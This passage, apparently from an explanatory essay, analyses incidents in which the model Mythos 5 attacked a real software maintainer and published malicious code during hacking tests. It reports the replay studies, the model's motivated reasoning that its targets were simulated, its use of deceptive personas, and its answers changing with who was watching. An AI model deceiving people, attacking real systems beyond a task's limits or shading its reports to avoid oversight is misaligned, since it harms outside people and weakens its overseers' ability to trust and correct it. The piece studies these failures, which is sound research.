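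Role play and changed belief are harder to rule out. The agent called the people it was targeting "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated parts of the exercise. Someone who lies to a character in a video game doesn't mean to deceive a person, even if a person she doesn't know about is typing the character's replies. So whether Mythos 5 intended to deceive a human depends partly on what it believed about the maintainer.

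### Replaying the attack

AISI returned to the incident in October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the aim was to find out how failures of alignment had contributed. (A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended.)

The experiments used a feature of long tasks. When a run becomes too long for a model to take in all at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "personas" and made up to 16 further edits, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then did one of two things with each version:

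- They let the model continue the task, with a simulator in place of the internet.
- They asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the edits did not reduce its attacks. Even with all 16 edits, it continued attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

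Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Anthropic also ran replays for its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

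Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 cited as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. Real programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, so the file was no evidence either way.

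All the invalid arguments were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion more often as the attack went on, although another model judged that in 18 of 25 runs the new observations were evidence against it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task.

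The maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that said so could be correct even if its reasons were bad. This probably doesn't explain the results for Mythos 5, which in only 9% of replays considered whether its tool results were simulated. It is a bigger problem for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of runs on a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, that model stated that its tool results were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5 and 1% or less for the newer Claude models. Those newer models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so their good behaviour may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

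### Anthropic's review of other incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in hacking tests that an outside partner built and Anthropic ran. The prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 generally referred to the internet it was using as a simulation.

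Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the original had clearly treated the results as signs of the real internet after about 1% of its actions. It had described them as part of the simulation after 72%, and hadn't considered the matter after the other 27%. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about its situation affected how it interpreted the evidence, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning".

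The researchers also paused the run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it said in 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen to almost zero. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not see the reply, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It took back the admission in 56% of those cases and stopped or scaled down its plan in only 7%.

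At one point in the run, when the researchers added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It continued in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. But when the researchers stated plainly that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

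Anthropic said in July that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Tools for interpreting the model's activations suggested that some of Claude's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it, but this evidence is weak because the tools can produce false descriptions.

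The run is more informative about intention. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 actions, tried one method after another as each failed, and carried out the plan about 1,300 actions later. That is much closer to Bratman's idea of an intention than preparing a rhyme a few words ahead. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the text, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. The model's persistence may be a kind of commitment, or it may just be a tendency to continue whatever the model has recently been doing. A person with a firm intention would reconsider it if she learned that the plan was forbidden, and she would still remember that it was forbidden three steps later.

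### What did Mythos 5 believe about the maintainer?

**One reading is that Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was simulated.** This fits what it wrote while working. Its arguments were bad, but motivated reasoning can produce sincere beliefs. A father who explains away every sign that his son is stealing may really believe the boy is innocent. But the edits changed what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer without changing what it did, so on this reading it must have had one belief while attacking and another when asked.

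**It believed the maintainer was real and attacked anyway.** This fits its answers to direct questions. The attack rate is less helpful than it looks, because what a system does depends on what it wants as well as on what it believes. Suppose that completing the task is worth 10 to the model, harming a real person costs it *L*, and its credence that the maintainer is real is *p*. Attacking is worthwhile if

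*10 > pL*

If *L* is 5, the model should attack regardless of what it believes. If *L* is 20, it should stop once *p* reaches 0.5. So its steady attack rate could mean it never came to believe the maintainer was real while attacking, or that it did and gave the harm little weight. In Anthropic's separate incident, a plain statement that the target was real stopped the original plan, which suggests the model there gave some weight to whether the target was real. AISI's instruction not to attack is harder to interpret, since a model might obey it without changing its view of the maintainer.

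**The model had no single belief.** Its answers depended on the wording of the question, how far the attack had gone and who would see them. In AISI's main comparison, two copies of the model started from the same summary. One was asked about harm, and the other continued the attack, which was a difficult task. If the believer is a thread, these copies were two believers and might have reached different conclusions.

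The third reading seems to fit the findings best, though a belief that changed during the attack would also explain many of them. In either case, Mythos 5 probably intended to mislead whoever was reading messages from its false identities. Whether it intended to mislead a real person remains uncertain and, as with Louis and the pedestrian, depends on how it saw the situation.

### What the theories of belief imply

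A representationalist would say that the experiments don't settle what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer during the attack. Its answers suggest that, when asked, it could form an internal state representing the maintainer as real, but that state may have been missing during the attack, or present without influencing its choices. It may even have had two conflicting states, each active in different circumstances. Researchers would have to examine its activations during the attack to decide between these possibilities.

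Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, could call Mythos 5 an in-between case of belief because, like Paul, who kept driving to the closed bridge, it had some of a believer's dispositions and lacked others. On Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, Mythos 5 could have believed that its target was real, since a system that doesn't care about harming people can believe this and still be disposed to attack.

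An interpretationist would look for the beliefs and desires that best explain everything Mythos 5 did. The hypothesis that it thought the maintainer was simulated doesn't predict its answers to direct questions. If it instead knew the maintainer was real but didn't care, that doesn't predict why it would deny the maintainer was real more often as the attack went on. A better interpretation may be that it wanted to finish the task and tended to accept whatever made its current plan seem permissible. This interpretation, which attributes to it a stable goal but an unstable belief about the maintainer, predicts both the growing denials and the one-sided arguments.

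In a contrasting case reported by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often. Its statements and actions changed together, which makes it easier to attribute a belief to the model under all three theories.

### Tests that would separate the readings

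Asking more questions is unlikely to help, because the questions themselves affect the answers. Better tests would make the maintainer's status matter to the model's own plans. An investigator could run these in a sealed simulation:

| Test | It believes the maintainer is simulated | It believes the maintainer is real | It has no single belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an equally easy target that is plainly simulated | No preference | Prefers the simulated target, if harm matters to it at all | Depends on how the prompt presents the choice |
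| Give it a second task that only a real person could help with | Looks for someone else | Asks the maintainer | Asks the maintainer, but treats them as simulated when attacking |
| Read its activations during the attack | Represents the maintainer as simulated | Represents the maintainer as real | The result changes with the task |

The second test is probably the most useful. Someone who believes the maintainer is simulated when that is convenient should still act on the belief when it becomes inconvenient. If a model treated the maintainer as simulated or real depending on which helped, it would not have a stable belief about them. The test works even if the model doesn't care about harm.

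The third test needs a probe that distinguishes real people from simulated ones. Researchers would have to train it on cases where neither answer benefits the model and check that it works on other tasks, since truth probes have often detected something other than truth. They could then edit the state the probe found. If changing "simulated" to "real" stopped the attack, the belief had helped cause it. If the edit changed only the model's statements about the maintainer, the state would look more like a source of explanations than a belief that guided its actions.

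All three tests also work only if the model mistakes the simulation for the real world. Newer models will be harder to fool, as GPT-6 Astra's results show.

### Training a system to report its beliefs

If developers could train a model to say what it believes, they would not have to infer its beliefs from other evidence. But trainers can reward only answers that look right to them, so the model might learn to say what people would conclude instead of what it believes. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

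Suppose trainers ask a model 1,000 questions and reward every answer that matches their own conclusion. They are wrong about 20 of them, and the model knows the right answers to all 1,000. Compare two policies:

- **Say what you believe.** The model earns 980 rewards, because the trainers mark 20 correct answers as wrong.
- **Say what the trainers will conclude.** The model earns all 1,000.

If the trainers remove the 20 questions, both policies earn 980 out of 980, so the honest policy still earns no more than the other. This argument assumes that rewards depend only on whether an answer matches the trainers' conclusion, and that the model can predict that conclusion. It doesn't show that training must produce a dishonest model, since the honest policy might be easier for the network to learn. But trainers can't tell from good scores which policy a model has learned.

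Trainers could encourage honesty by asking questions whose answers they secretly know, such as whether a person in an exercise is real. But the model might learn to be honest only when it suspects that they can check. Trainers would still have to rely on its honesty carrying over to the most important cases, where it has evidence they lack. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often in "private", which is a small sign that a model's reports can depend on who will read them.

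The argument also assumes that the model has a belief to report. If Mythos 5 had no single belief about the maintainer, training it to give the same answer whenever someone asked would not reveal what it had believed all along. Training might give the model a new belief if the model also acted on that answer. If training changed only its answers, the model would answer more consistently but still act as it would have without the training.
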